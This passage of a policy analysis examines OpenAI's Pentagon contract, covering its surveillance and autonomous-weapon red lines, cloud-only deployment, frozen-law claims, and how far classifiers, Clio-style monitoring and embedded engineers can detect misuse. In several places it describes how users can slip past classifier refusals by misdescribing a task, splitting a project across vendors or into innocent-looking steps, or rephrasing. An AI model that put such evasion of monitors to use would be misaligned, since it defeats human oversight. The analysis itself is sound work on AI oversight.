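The exclusion's scope is also unclear. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, and whether an excluded agency could ask another Pentagon office to run a task for it. US Cyber Command is a military command, so it probably falls outside the exclusion, but it works closely with the NSA. OpenAI has had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, according to Poulson, who notes that the company had earlier recruited the command's former chief, Paul Nakasone.

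An intelligence agency might not need OpenAI's contract to use its models. In 2025, Microsoft obtained approval to offer them on its Top Secret cloud. If an agency buys access from Microsoft, Microsoft's terms presumably apply, and nothing OpenAI has published shows that the March exclusion covers those sales.

### Whether an autonomous weapon needs the model on board

OpenAI wrote that a fully autonomous weapon would require edge deployment, and the contract covers only cloud deployment. This argument does not depend on how the contract's clauses are read. OpenAI also cited its safety stack, its staff and existing law, but it put cloud-only deployment first when explaining why its red line on autonomous weapons would hold where Anthropic feared its own would not.

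The negotiators had discussed the same solution with Anthropic, which rejected it. In Anthropic's view, modern military networks have no sharp line between cloud and edge. The Atlantic explains that mesh networks, in which devices pass data to one another, can connect battlefield drones to distant data centers. The military also wants to keep those connections working, because the most capable models are in the data centers.

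A simple hypothetical strike shows what the restriction changes. A surveillance drone films a truck, and an armed drone later attacks it.

| Step | What happens | Effect of keeping OpenAI's model in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A small program on the surveillance drone picks out the truck in the video | OpenAI's model cannot run on the drone, though other software can |
| Network | A radio or satellite link carries the images to a data center | The strike depends on this link, which an enemy may jam |
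| Model in the cloud | OpenAI's model compares the images with intelligence reports and proposes the truck as a target | None |
| Operator | An officer approves or rejects the target | None |
| Weapon | The armed drone receives the coordinates and steers itself to the truck | OpenAI's model cannot steer from on board, but it could send instructions over the link |

The Pentagon could make this chain fully autonomous by removing the officer and connecting the model's output directly to the system that sends orders to the armed drone. The model would then choose the target and order the attack without a human decision, while still running in the data center. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that a human pilot can already steer a drone from far away, so an AI in the cloud could too. OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons require edge deployment is therefore wrong.

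Cloud-only deployment rules out some weapons. A drone that has to keep fighting after it loses contact cannot rely on a model in the cloud, and the delay on a satellite link would make it hard for a large language model to steer it during the last seconds of an attack. Jamming is a major reason armies want autonomy on the weapon itself.

But autonomous weapons don't need ChatGPT. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August 2026 on fully autonomous drones that run machine learning software on Nvidia chips. Small, specialized programs suit that job better than a model that needs a data center. Anthropic thought the cloud term made no difference because, according to Zvi, it expected any such use of its models to run in the cloud anyway.

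OpenAI also gives the operator's step too little attention in its argument. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09 under President Biden, is less worried about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A model in the cloud can supply such a dashboard. Laperruque gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system whose users spent less than a minute on each target it generated. Officers were part of that process too, and one described the job as being a stamp of approval.

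The cloud restriction is more valuable for letting OpenAI run its classifiers on requests to the model, so the company may be able to block a request to choose a target. OpenAI would lose that ability if it handed over a copy for use on a drone. Even in the cloud, a classifier might not detect that the officer was gone, since the prompt could look the same either way.

### Whether the contract freezes today's rules

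Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress. Doing so could immediately weaken a contract that banned only what Pentagon policy forbids. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if the rules change.

The published text barely supports this. Directive 3000.09 is the only authority it cites with the date of a particular version, January 25, 2023. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA of 1978" are part of the usual names of those laws, which Congress has amended many times. The contract gives no date for Executive Order 12333 and refers to other Pentagon directives only as "applicable".

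The dated reference to the 2023 directive introduces the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", with no date. If Hegseth issued a new directive in 2027 that required no human judgment for a certain class of drones, OpenAI could argue that the Pentagon still had to test those drones to the 2023 standard. It would have much more trouble arguing that the 2023 rule on human judgment still applied.

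OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, read the phrase more broadly, saying the company had intended it to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed". Astral Codex Ten calls this reading highly non-standard, and the expert its contributors consulted agreed. Jain was also unconvinced, telling Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. The amendment of March 2 did not resolve this, because it also refers to "applicable laws", which a lawyer consulted by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard called a moving target.

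The unpublished parts of the contract could still prove OpenAI right. Washington Technology gives an example of wording that would do so, a line that incorporates the listed rules "as in effect on" a certain date. The Pentagon could let OpenAI publish such a line without revealing much. Until one appears, the natural reading is that the contract applies the rules as they change, with a possible exception for weapons testing.

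A freeze would also not restrict conduct that is already lawful. The 2023 directive permits some autonomous weapons, and agencies could already buy Americans' data in February 2026. The March amendment does more about bought data than a freeze could, because it restricts something that current law allows.

### Termination and control of the safety stack

OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated it, "as with any contract", and that it did not expect this to happen. It would first have to establish a breach of clauses that mostly refer to laws and policies the government itself interprets. The company did not publish how much notice it must give, how long the Pentagon would have to correct a violation, or how disputes would be handled.

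Tillipman argues that termination comes too late. By the time a company uses it, the Pentagon has already done whatever the company objected to, and a formal dispute can take months or years. Termination would also affect every office in order to stop one, as would withholding a new model.

OpenAI's remedies in a dispute also depend on the type of contract. In March, Tillipman could not tell which type OpenAI had signed. Documents that The Intercept obtained show the February deal as an amendment to OpenAI's prototype agreement of July 2025. The standard dispute rules do not cover that agreement, so OpenAI has whatever remedies it negotiated, which could be better or worse than the usual ones.

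The Pentagon might also refuse to give up OpenAI's models. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. OpenAI could face the same response once commanders depend on its models.

The clauses have some legal value even where they only repeat the law. OpenAI could hardly sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but with the law written into its contract, it could treat the same violation as a breach, as Washington Technology points out.

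OpenAI is relying mainly on the safety stack, which could block a forbidden use before anyone has to argue about it. If a classifier blocks a lawful use, it is unclear whether the contract gives the Pentagon the right to make OpenAI remove the block. OpenAI claims full discretion, but it has not published the clause that grants it. In January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to use models free of policy constraints on lawful military work, and Tillipman thinks this order can cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

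Zvi describes two theories of which safeguards a vendor may build into its system. OpenAI seems to believe it can deliver any safety stack it chooses and that the Pentagon will respect the refusals. During the failed talks, both Anthropic and the Pentagon feared or hoped that an "all lawful use" clause would make it improper to build a system that refuses lawful requests. Under the second theory, a vendor needs a prohibition in the contract before it can safely block anything lawful.

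If the second theory is right, the March amendment strengthened OpenAI's position on surveillance, because the agreement now has a clause that supports a classifier blocking the monitoring of Americans. The amendment did not strengthen OpenAI's position on weapons. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who commented on the amendment, noted that it did not address them and was not presented as doing so. A classifier that refused to direct an autonomous weapon where Pentagon policy allowed one would be blocking a lawful purpose, and OpenAI could defend the refusal only by claiming discretion.

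Altman's remarks to his staff suggest he expected to rely on goodwill. According to Tillipman, he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped OpenAI would have the best models and that the government would want to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

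### Amodei's memo

Dario Amodei attacked the deal within hours of its announcement in a 1,600-word memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked the following week. He wrote that safeguards like OpenAI's "don't have zero efficacy" but are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. The percentages are a rhetorical guess, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* sets out his reasons for them in some detail.

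His main argument was that a model lacks the facts it would need to apply the red lines, such as whether a human will review its answer, whether the people in a dataset are Americans, or whether customers consented to the use of their data. A user can also get around a refusal by giving a false description of what the model is analyzing. This is a strong objection to any claim that the safety stack can verify compliance with the red lines by itself. It is weaker against the safeguards as a whole, since OpenAI also planned to have staff with the customer who might know some of these facts.

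Amodei also drew on his experience with Palantir, which had offered both Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier to block certain uses. He thought Palantir saw the product mainly as a way to placate unhappy employees. His view may have been fair to Palantir, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety stack. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans said the company was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon contracts.

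Amodei anticipated the problem with frozen law in the memo. He wrote that Hegseth could change the policy on human involvement in firing weapons on his own, so it was not "a real constraint". He described the policy as requiring a human in the loop, but Directive 3000.09 does not require one. That makes his case stronger, because even the current rule does not rule out weapons that fire without a human decision.

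In the memo, Amodei called OpenAI's employees gullible and described Altman's statements as lies. He later apologized for the tone and said the memo, written in a chaotic few hours, did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). Altman told his employees that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

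OpenAI maintained that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But on March 4 Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, said that the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". According to The Decoder, the two sides had set aside three months to work out the technical mechanisms and the specific uses. So the safety stack for classified networks was not yet final when Altman defended it and Amodei criticized it.

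### The deployment since March 2026

The amendment had not been formally signed when Axios first reported it, and OpenAI's announcement records no later change to the terms. The Pentagon then included OpenAI in its eight agreements of May 1 for classified networks. In July, Warren asked Hegseth to answer by July 20 whether the language OpenAI had accepted by May 1 was the same as in February, and whether he planned to modify Directive 3000.09.

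OpenAI repeated its position in September, after the release of the contract documents. The files included a version requesting "minimal refusal rates", which both sides called an unsigned draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement prohibits use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. The published clauses attach conditions to these red lines, so either the signed contract is stricter than the part OpenAI released, or the spokesperson left out the conditions.

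By then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers, so OpenAI's safeguards on those networks have probably had some use. OpenAI has not published results from them. A count of blocked requests, even without details, would help outsiders judge whether the safety stack does anything a contract clause could not.

OpenAI planned the launch of ChatGPT on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal separately from the classified agreement. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on February 9, more than two weeks before that agreement. The portal had three million potential users. In June, OpenAI expected to start in early July, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). The Pentagon opened the service, called ChatGPT Mil, on August 31 after months of security testing, according to *The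 US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

ChatGPT Mil is approved for Impact Level 5. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fairly ordinary office tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can chat with it, work with files and build custom versions for repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms.

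Nobody is likely to direct a weapon from this portal, but the surveillance limits could matter there. Data from brokers need not be classified, so an official could ask ChatGPT about a file of Americans' movements without using a classified network. OpenAI presented the February clauses as terms for classified environments, so it is unclear whether they also cover the version that most Pentagon employees can use.

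## Safety classifiers: what a vendor can tell from prompts

OpenAI wrote that it could "independently verify" the Pentagon's compliance with its red lines, and the only method it named was running and updating classifiers. For that to work, a classifier has to recognize violations, usually from prompts and answers alone. OpenAI also has to know roughly how many violations the classifier misses. Without that figure, a month with no flags could mean either that the Pentagon kept to the red lines or that the classifier missed violations.

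### Training a classifier and choosing a threshold

A safety classifier is often a language model that is smaller and cheaper to run than the model it guards. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, among the best-documented examples, block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content in that field. Anthropic has a language model write many harmless and forbidden example conversations from the list, then trains the classifier to tell them apart. The trained classifier scores how likely a new conversation is to be forbidden.

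The first version of Constitutional Classifiers checked prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that reads each part of an answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless without it.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reacts. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden requests but also flags more harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic chose a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, blocking more requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

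Anthropic went further in biology, having Fable 5 block almost all biology questions at launch even though it knew this would frustrate legitimate researchers. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards cut the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. By September 2026, Anthropic counted biology among the categories with its lowest false-alarm rates, so a vendor can start with strict blocking and reduce false alarms later.

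A threshold that suits one kind of traffic may not suit another. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same systems refused less, 0.073% and 0.038%, but expert material can push the rate up. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that this version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a fairly easy test and 26% of those in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so better technology may solve part of the problem. But a military customer sends a great deal of expert material about weapons, and a vendor that tuned its classifier on public conversations would not know its false-alarm rate on that material until it had measured it.

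When the classifier flags something, the system can block the request, log it or send it to a person for review. On the Fable models, a flagged request either pauses the conversation or goes to a less capable model. Blocking works immediately and needs no staff, but each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Logging avoids these interruptions but achieves nothing unless someone reads the log, which was the problem with the risk scores in Claude Gov. A human reviewer can consider the context but is much slower. Vendors can also act on a user's whole record. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks with GPT-5.5 combine monitoring of individual conversations with enforcement against accounts.

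### False alarms in a hypothetical deployment

Suppose that military users send a model one million requests a day and that ten of them cross a red line. Suppose also that the classifier detects 95% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. On an average day, it catches 9.5 of the ten forbidden requests but also flags about 5,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who opens a flagged request at random therefore has a 1 in 527 chance of finding a real violation.

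If each flag takes five minutes to check, the vendor needs about 417 hours of review a day, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. On a classified network, all of them would need security clearances. They would probably also get careless, since most would go days without seeing a genuine case.

The workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Review time per day | Share of flags that are real |
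|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 417 hours | 1 in 527 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 84 hours | 1 in 106 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 42 hours | 1 in 54 |
| 0.005% | 50 | 5 hours | 1 in 6 |

Better detection would hardly change these numbers, because a perfect detector would find only one more violation every two days. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on setting thresholds for language model classifiers, makes the same point with an email example, in which a 1% false-alarm rate sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day and a 1.5% rate sends them 750. A test with equal numbers of good and bad emails would not reveal that half-point difference.

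The table keeps detection at 95%, but a vendor that lowers the false-alarm rate just by raising the threshold will also miss more violations. To reduce false alarms and keep detection high, it needs a better classifier. Anthropic has shown that this is possible, at least for weapons content.

The newest system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper works in two stages. The first is a probe that takes very little compute to run while the model writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combined the two scores. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because flagged conversations only went on to a closer check. Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for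 the first version of the Constitutional Classifiers.

Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.05%. At that rate, the vendor in the hypothetical deployment would need five or six reviewers instead of 52. It could reduce that number further by having a stronger model examine each flag before a person does. Users can still try to disguise a forbidden request, though Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours trying and found only one serious weakness in this system.

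False alarms are manageable when a classifier is meant to detect weapons instructions, because a reviewer can read the conversation and see whether it contains them. When the concern is surveillance, a reviewer may read the whole conversation and still not know whether it was part of surveillance.

### Forbidden content

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who receives them, and very few people have a good reason to ask for them. The text therefore contains most of the information a classifier needs to recognize the danger.

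In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier of this kind for nuclear weapons, which it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of prompts to test it, and the NNSA checked the results. Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones.

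The classifier's zero false alarms in testing are weaker evidence than they look. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier's overall accuracy was 96.2%, and since all its mistakes were missed weapons queries, only about a quarter of the prompts can have been harmless. If there were 80 harmless prompts and the classifier got them all right, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%, at 95% confidence. That rate would apply to conversations about nuclear topics, which most users rarely have but staff at a nuclear weapons command have all day.

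Anthropic also ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, where it flagged some harmless conversations, including some about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which summarizes many flagged conversations together, identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging for a product open to the public. But a Pentagon analyst who follows Iran's nuclear program would set off the same false alarms, and looking at current events might not help rule them out, because the analyst really is interested in how far along a weapon is.

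The user's purpose matters somewhat even with nuclear content. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that a vendor may struggle to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to build a bomb. A cautious vendor can refuse both, since the researcher has other ways to get the information.

### Forbidden purposes

Surveillance with an AI model consists largely of ordinary requests. An analyst might ask the model to translate some posts, extract the names, match them to addresses and sort the people by how often they visited a certain building. A city planner or a fraud investigator could ask for similar things. A vendor that refused all such requests would make its model useless for office work.

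OpenAI has some experience looking for surveillance among its users. Its *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that the company banned because they seemed linked to the Chinese government. One user wanted help writing a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Another wanted promotional materials and project plans for a tool to scan social media for political and religious content.

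These users said what the tools were for, which made the cases much easier to recognize. Neither asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a government body had ever used the tools. Other requests were harder to judge from their text. One user asked for daily summaries of news relevant to China, including the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A journalist could have sent the same prompt, so OpenAI must have relied partly on who it thought the user was.

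That clue is much less useful at the Pentagon. Everyone on the network works for the government or one of its contractors, and many of them study people abroad as part of their job. An official who wanted to monitor Americans would also have little reason to explain the project to the model.

Whether a search crosses a red line can depend entirely on where the data came from. During its failed talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. It objected to the use of Claude on commercial data about Americans, so the same question could be allowed for one file and forbidden for another. A classifier might not be able to identify the source from a list of names and dates.

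OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan conceded part of this, telling Transformer, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets," but she maintained that the contract prohibits mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys bulk smartphone location data and doesn't think it needs a warrant. The March exclusion of intelligence agencies should cover the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not the other parts of the military that have bought such data.

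A vendor may also not know how the government interprets the law. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that electronic location tracking required a warrant. Laperruque writes that the executive branch has never publicly explained how buying the same kind of data complies with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has reviewed the practice. His examples of what the military might use OpenAI's tools for include finding travel patterns in the large stretches of the border that the government has designated as "National Defense Areas", and assessing threats before sending troops to US cities. OpenAI can't train a classifier to flag the unlawful versions of these tasks if the government keeps its view of the law secret. It could apply its own view, but a flag would then show a disagreement with the government about the law rather than a verified violation.

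A vendor could avoid some of this by choosing a cruder rule that a classifier can apply, such as flagging any request to analyze the movements of many people inside the United States. That would catch a good deal of surveillance, whatever its legal basis, but it would also flag evacuation plans and the movements of the military's own personnel. Anthropic's commercial classifiers have already made a similar mistake, often flagging people who wanted help with a résumé. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper on a tool for studying how people use Claude, suggests this happened because résumés are full of personal details, which also appear in the "targeting or tracking" that Anthropic's policy bans. Pentagon staff would presumably want help with the personnel records they keep on millions of people, and those requests could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

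The red line on weapons has the same problem, since a request for a target does not show whether an officer will review the answer. The vendor can see a little more if the model acts as an agent, because the log then includes the commands it sends to other software. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which compares 17 ways of setting up a monitor for AI agents, found that monitors focused on an agent's actions generally separated misuse from harmless work well. Such a monitor might notice a model at the Pentagon sending attack orders directly to a drone, but the vendor would still need to know whether the drone waits for a person to confirm them.

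### Patterns across many requests

When no single request reveals the purpose, a vendor can look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic built Clio to do this without its staff having to read everyone's conversations. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio groups similar summaries, and the model describes each group. Clio then discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information.

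Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it categorized them with 94% accuracy. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a full day of the hypothetical million requests would cost roughly $490, which would not stop a vendor from doing this for a government customer.

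Clio has found violations that a classifier looking at one conversation at a time would have missed. In one case, many accounts had been asking Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. A surveillance program could produce a similar pattern, such as thousands of requests from one office to match names with locations.

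To act on a finding like that, Anthropic has to give up some of the privacy protection. When it uses Clio for safety investigations, it keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorized employees may see those results. A government customer would have to agree to this, and even some commercial customers don't. Anthropic leaves them out of its Clio investigations because their contracts forbid it to retain their data.

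*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) goes further than earlier research in connecting evidence across accounts. It describes a monitor that accumulates evidence from many users while they work, instead of judging each conversation separately. In tests that hid harmful projects among a large number of harmless coding conversations, it found misuse that ordinary monitors could not. This could help a vendor detect a harmful task shared by many employees. The 17 monitors in the October benchmark did less well on harmful tasks that someone had divided into innocent-looking steps. They could often detect that a conversation was harmful overall, but all of them were poor at finding where the harm began, which a vendor needs to know to block surveillance before it happens.

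Better software won't remove some limits on what a vendor can tell from prompts. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio cannot establish what a user intends, is of little use for a single extreme case because it looks for patterns, and cannot prove that a behavior is absent. OpenAI has promised to verify that the Pentagon does not cross the company's red lines, which requires something close to such a proof.

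A vendor may also see only part of the project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that the people OpenAI investigates rarely use only one platform. The Pentagon has several vendors on its classified networks, so an office could use one company's model to extract names and another's to match them to locations, perhaps just because each is better at its part. Neither vendor's logs would then contain the whole project.

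None of these publications measures how well a classifier detects mass surveillance or military targeting. Anthropic's numbers are for weapons content. The research on patterns used artificial misuse or violations by members of the public, and OpenAI's report on the Chinese accounts gives no detection rate. OpenAI may have better results from its own tests, but a convincing test would be hard to run without examples of what the Pentagon actually does.

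### Missing facts and secrecy

Information about the data and its users would help a vendor more than a better classifier. If each dataset were labeled with its source and whether it contained Americans' records, the system could check many surveillance cases almost mechanically. The user's role and current assignment would also help, since a request about a US citizen means something different from a personnel clerk than from an intelligence analyst. Logs that connect accounts in the same office would let the vendor look for patterns across those accounts. The Pentagon probably has much of this information already, because it has to decide who may open which files.

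Secrecy rules restrict what the vendor can do with this information. People need a clearance and a work-related reason to see classified information, so OpenAI can't simply have its ordinary safety staff review the logs. The logs are at least as secret as the prompts in them and have to stay on the Secret network. That makes it hard to compare activity there with activity on an unclassified network, where an official may have prepared the data. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to update its classifiers as promised, because its engineers can't take false alarms from actual use off the network to train the next version.

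Clio-style summaries could be a compromise. The government might let a vendor see that an office had sent 10,000 requests about people's movements without releasing the requests themselves. But *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information can leak through Clio's summaries despite its layers of protection. A security officer would worry that secrets could leak the same way, and might refuse to release anything useful.

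The nuclear project shows that a vendor and a government agency can work around secrecy when both want to. The NNSA could not share everything it knew about weapons, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations. The agency therefore wrote its list of indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. The Pentagon could do the same for surveillance by describing realistic violations and helping OpenAI invent examples. It may be less willing than the NNSA, however, because it would be helping a contractor catch the Pentagon's own staff rather than members of the public who might want a bomb.

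## Company staff working inside the deployment

Another of OpenAI's safeguards is the cleared employees it says are "in the loop" at the Pentagon. The best argument for having them is that an engineer who helped load a list of names might know who compiled it and why, which a classifier can't detect from the list alone. How much these employees can limit the Pentagon depends on what they get to see and whom they may tell about it.

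### What "in the loop" could mean

OpenAI says forward-deployed engineers help the government use its models, while safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop" and "help improve systems over time". The company offers both groups as "additional assurance" that nobody will use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but it doesn't explain what they would do to prevent it, and "in the loop" could describe at least four different jobs.

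Company staff would have the most control if they approved each use before it went ahead, but this is impractical except in rare cases. According to Warren, the Pentagon reported when it announced its May 1 agreements that 1.3 million of its employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Even if there were only 20 million prompts and each approval took one minute, the vendors would need about 280 people working eight-hour shifts every day. The classified networks presumably carry less traffic, but Sam Altman had already told OpenAI staff that they do not get to make operational decisions.

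Employees could instead review a sample of requests afterward. In the earlier hypothetical deployment, ten of the million requests made each day are forbidden. Ten reviewers who spent five minutes on each request could read almost 1,000 a day, and if they picked them at random, they would find a violation about once every three months. They would find many more if a classifier chose the sample, but they would miss the violations that the classifier failed to flag.

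An engineer could also advise an office on how to set up the model, and then leave. Setup is a good time to object to a bad design, such as a system that sends targets the model selects to a drone without human approval. But if the office adds an approval step in response, it could remove that step a month later without telling anyone at OpenAI.

The weakest role for company staff is to be available when the customer calls. OpenAI's wording best fits staff who give advice and are available when called, although researchers who "improve systems" must see at least some examples of what went wrong.

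### The staff clause and the redacted section

The amended contract of February 27, 2026, which The Intercept obtained, is more specific about where OpenAI's engineers may go than about what they may do there. They are to help government employees set up and use OpenAI's system. OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations in a region or field. The clause also covers service and theater components, the forces under those commands. Some OpenAI engineers could therefore work close to the officers who choose targets.

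The parts of this clause that The Intercept quotes don't give engineers a right to inspect the Pentagon's work or stop it. The section called "System Oversight" may include such a right, but the government blacked out its entire text. The title could refer to OpenAI's oversight of how the Pentagon uses the system, or to the Pentagon's oversight of a product it has bought.

The documents the Pentagon released about Google and xAI contain no such section. This might mean OpenAI negotiated something its rivals did not, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' contracts for classified networks, so it is too early to say. Warren wrote in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the agreements beyond the permission for "lawful operational use", and she asked for the full terms of all eight.

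OpenAI has not announced how many engineers it sends, either. Poulson cites procurement data showing that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million of the $200 million allowed under OpenAI's 2025 agreement. That would pay for perhaps a handful of engineers for a year. The classified work may have brought in more money, or OpenAI may cover some of the cost itself.

### What the 2025 agreements let the companies learn

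The July 2025 prototype agreements already gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI some access to the Pentagon's thinking. Under an "information sharing" provision, the companies could receive test datasets for military uses and plans for adopting AI, besides briefings on missions and threats. In return, they would tell the Pentagon how well their models performed, where others were using them, and what future versions might do. Google also agreed to explain how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

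Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would also join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis and decide what to do at each stage. If, for example, officers ran short of time and stopped checking the model's suggestions, OpenAI would have a realistic example of how its limit on weapons might fail. It could also use the test datasets to measure how often its classifiers flag legitimate military work.

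But officers know the vendor is watching during an exercise, and the Pentagon chooses what a briefing covers. The agreements also describe a different purpose, which is to refine the models for fields such as intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the terms show engineers "working in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance and killing, which in her view casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. The terms do show close cooperation, but that closeness is also what would let an engineer notice a problem.

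### What an engineer sees that a log does not

Suppose a military command asks an OpenAI engineer to help it build a tool that ranks buildings for a drone to watch. At the planning meeting, the engineer learns that some of the data came from a commercial broker and includes information about Americans. The engineer also learns that one officer will approve several hundred rankings an hour. OpenAI's log would show a long series of requests to rank buildings, but neither of those facts.

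Users also ask the vendor's engineers for help. A user whose requests the model keeps refusing may well ask an engineer how to get around the refusals, and will probably explain the project in the process. The same user might appear in a log only as someone who rephrased a question several times and then gave up.

Engineers have these advantages over any classifier only when they are present, and a few engineers can't attend the meetings of every office that uses the model. They mostly see the offices that ask for help, and an office that knew it was breaking the rules would have little reason to ask. Company staff should therefore be fairly good at catching honest mistakes and careless designs, but much worse at catching deliberate violations, which worry critics most.

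### Who controls the clearance

A company can sponsor its employees for security clearances but can't grant them. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, which also cleared Anthropic as a company, arranges the investigations and decides. Even a cleared engineer needs a work-related reason to see a particular piece of classified information, and the office that holds it has a large say in whether the engineer has such a reason.

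One way for the Pentagon to remove a troublesome engineer would be to withdraw the engineer's clearance, which is a slow and formal process. A contractor's employee can contest the decision and ask for a hearing, though the courts rarely question the outcome. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance.

The government could end the engineer's access to one network or building far more easily than it could revoke the engineer's clearance. A commander could decide that the project no longer required outside help. The engineer would keep the clearance and have nothing to appeal. Federal law forbids officials to pull a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report of wrongdoing, but it would be hard to prove that a commander had stopped inviting someone to meetings for that reason. The customer could also complain to OpenAI, which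 might quietly reassign the engineer to avoid a dispute.

### Whom an employee may tell

Suppose the engineer at the command discovers that an office is using the model in a classified project to track Americans with bought location data. Telling a reporter, or a colleague without the necessary clearance, could be a crime.

The main whistleblower law for employees of defense contractors is section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code. It forbids a contractor to punish an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing to any of these recipients:

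- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general, the independent watchdog inside an agency
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress
- a Pentagon employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract
- the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the contractor whose job includes dealing with misconduct

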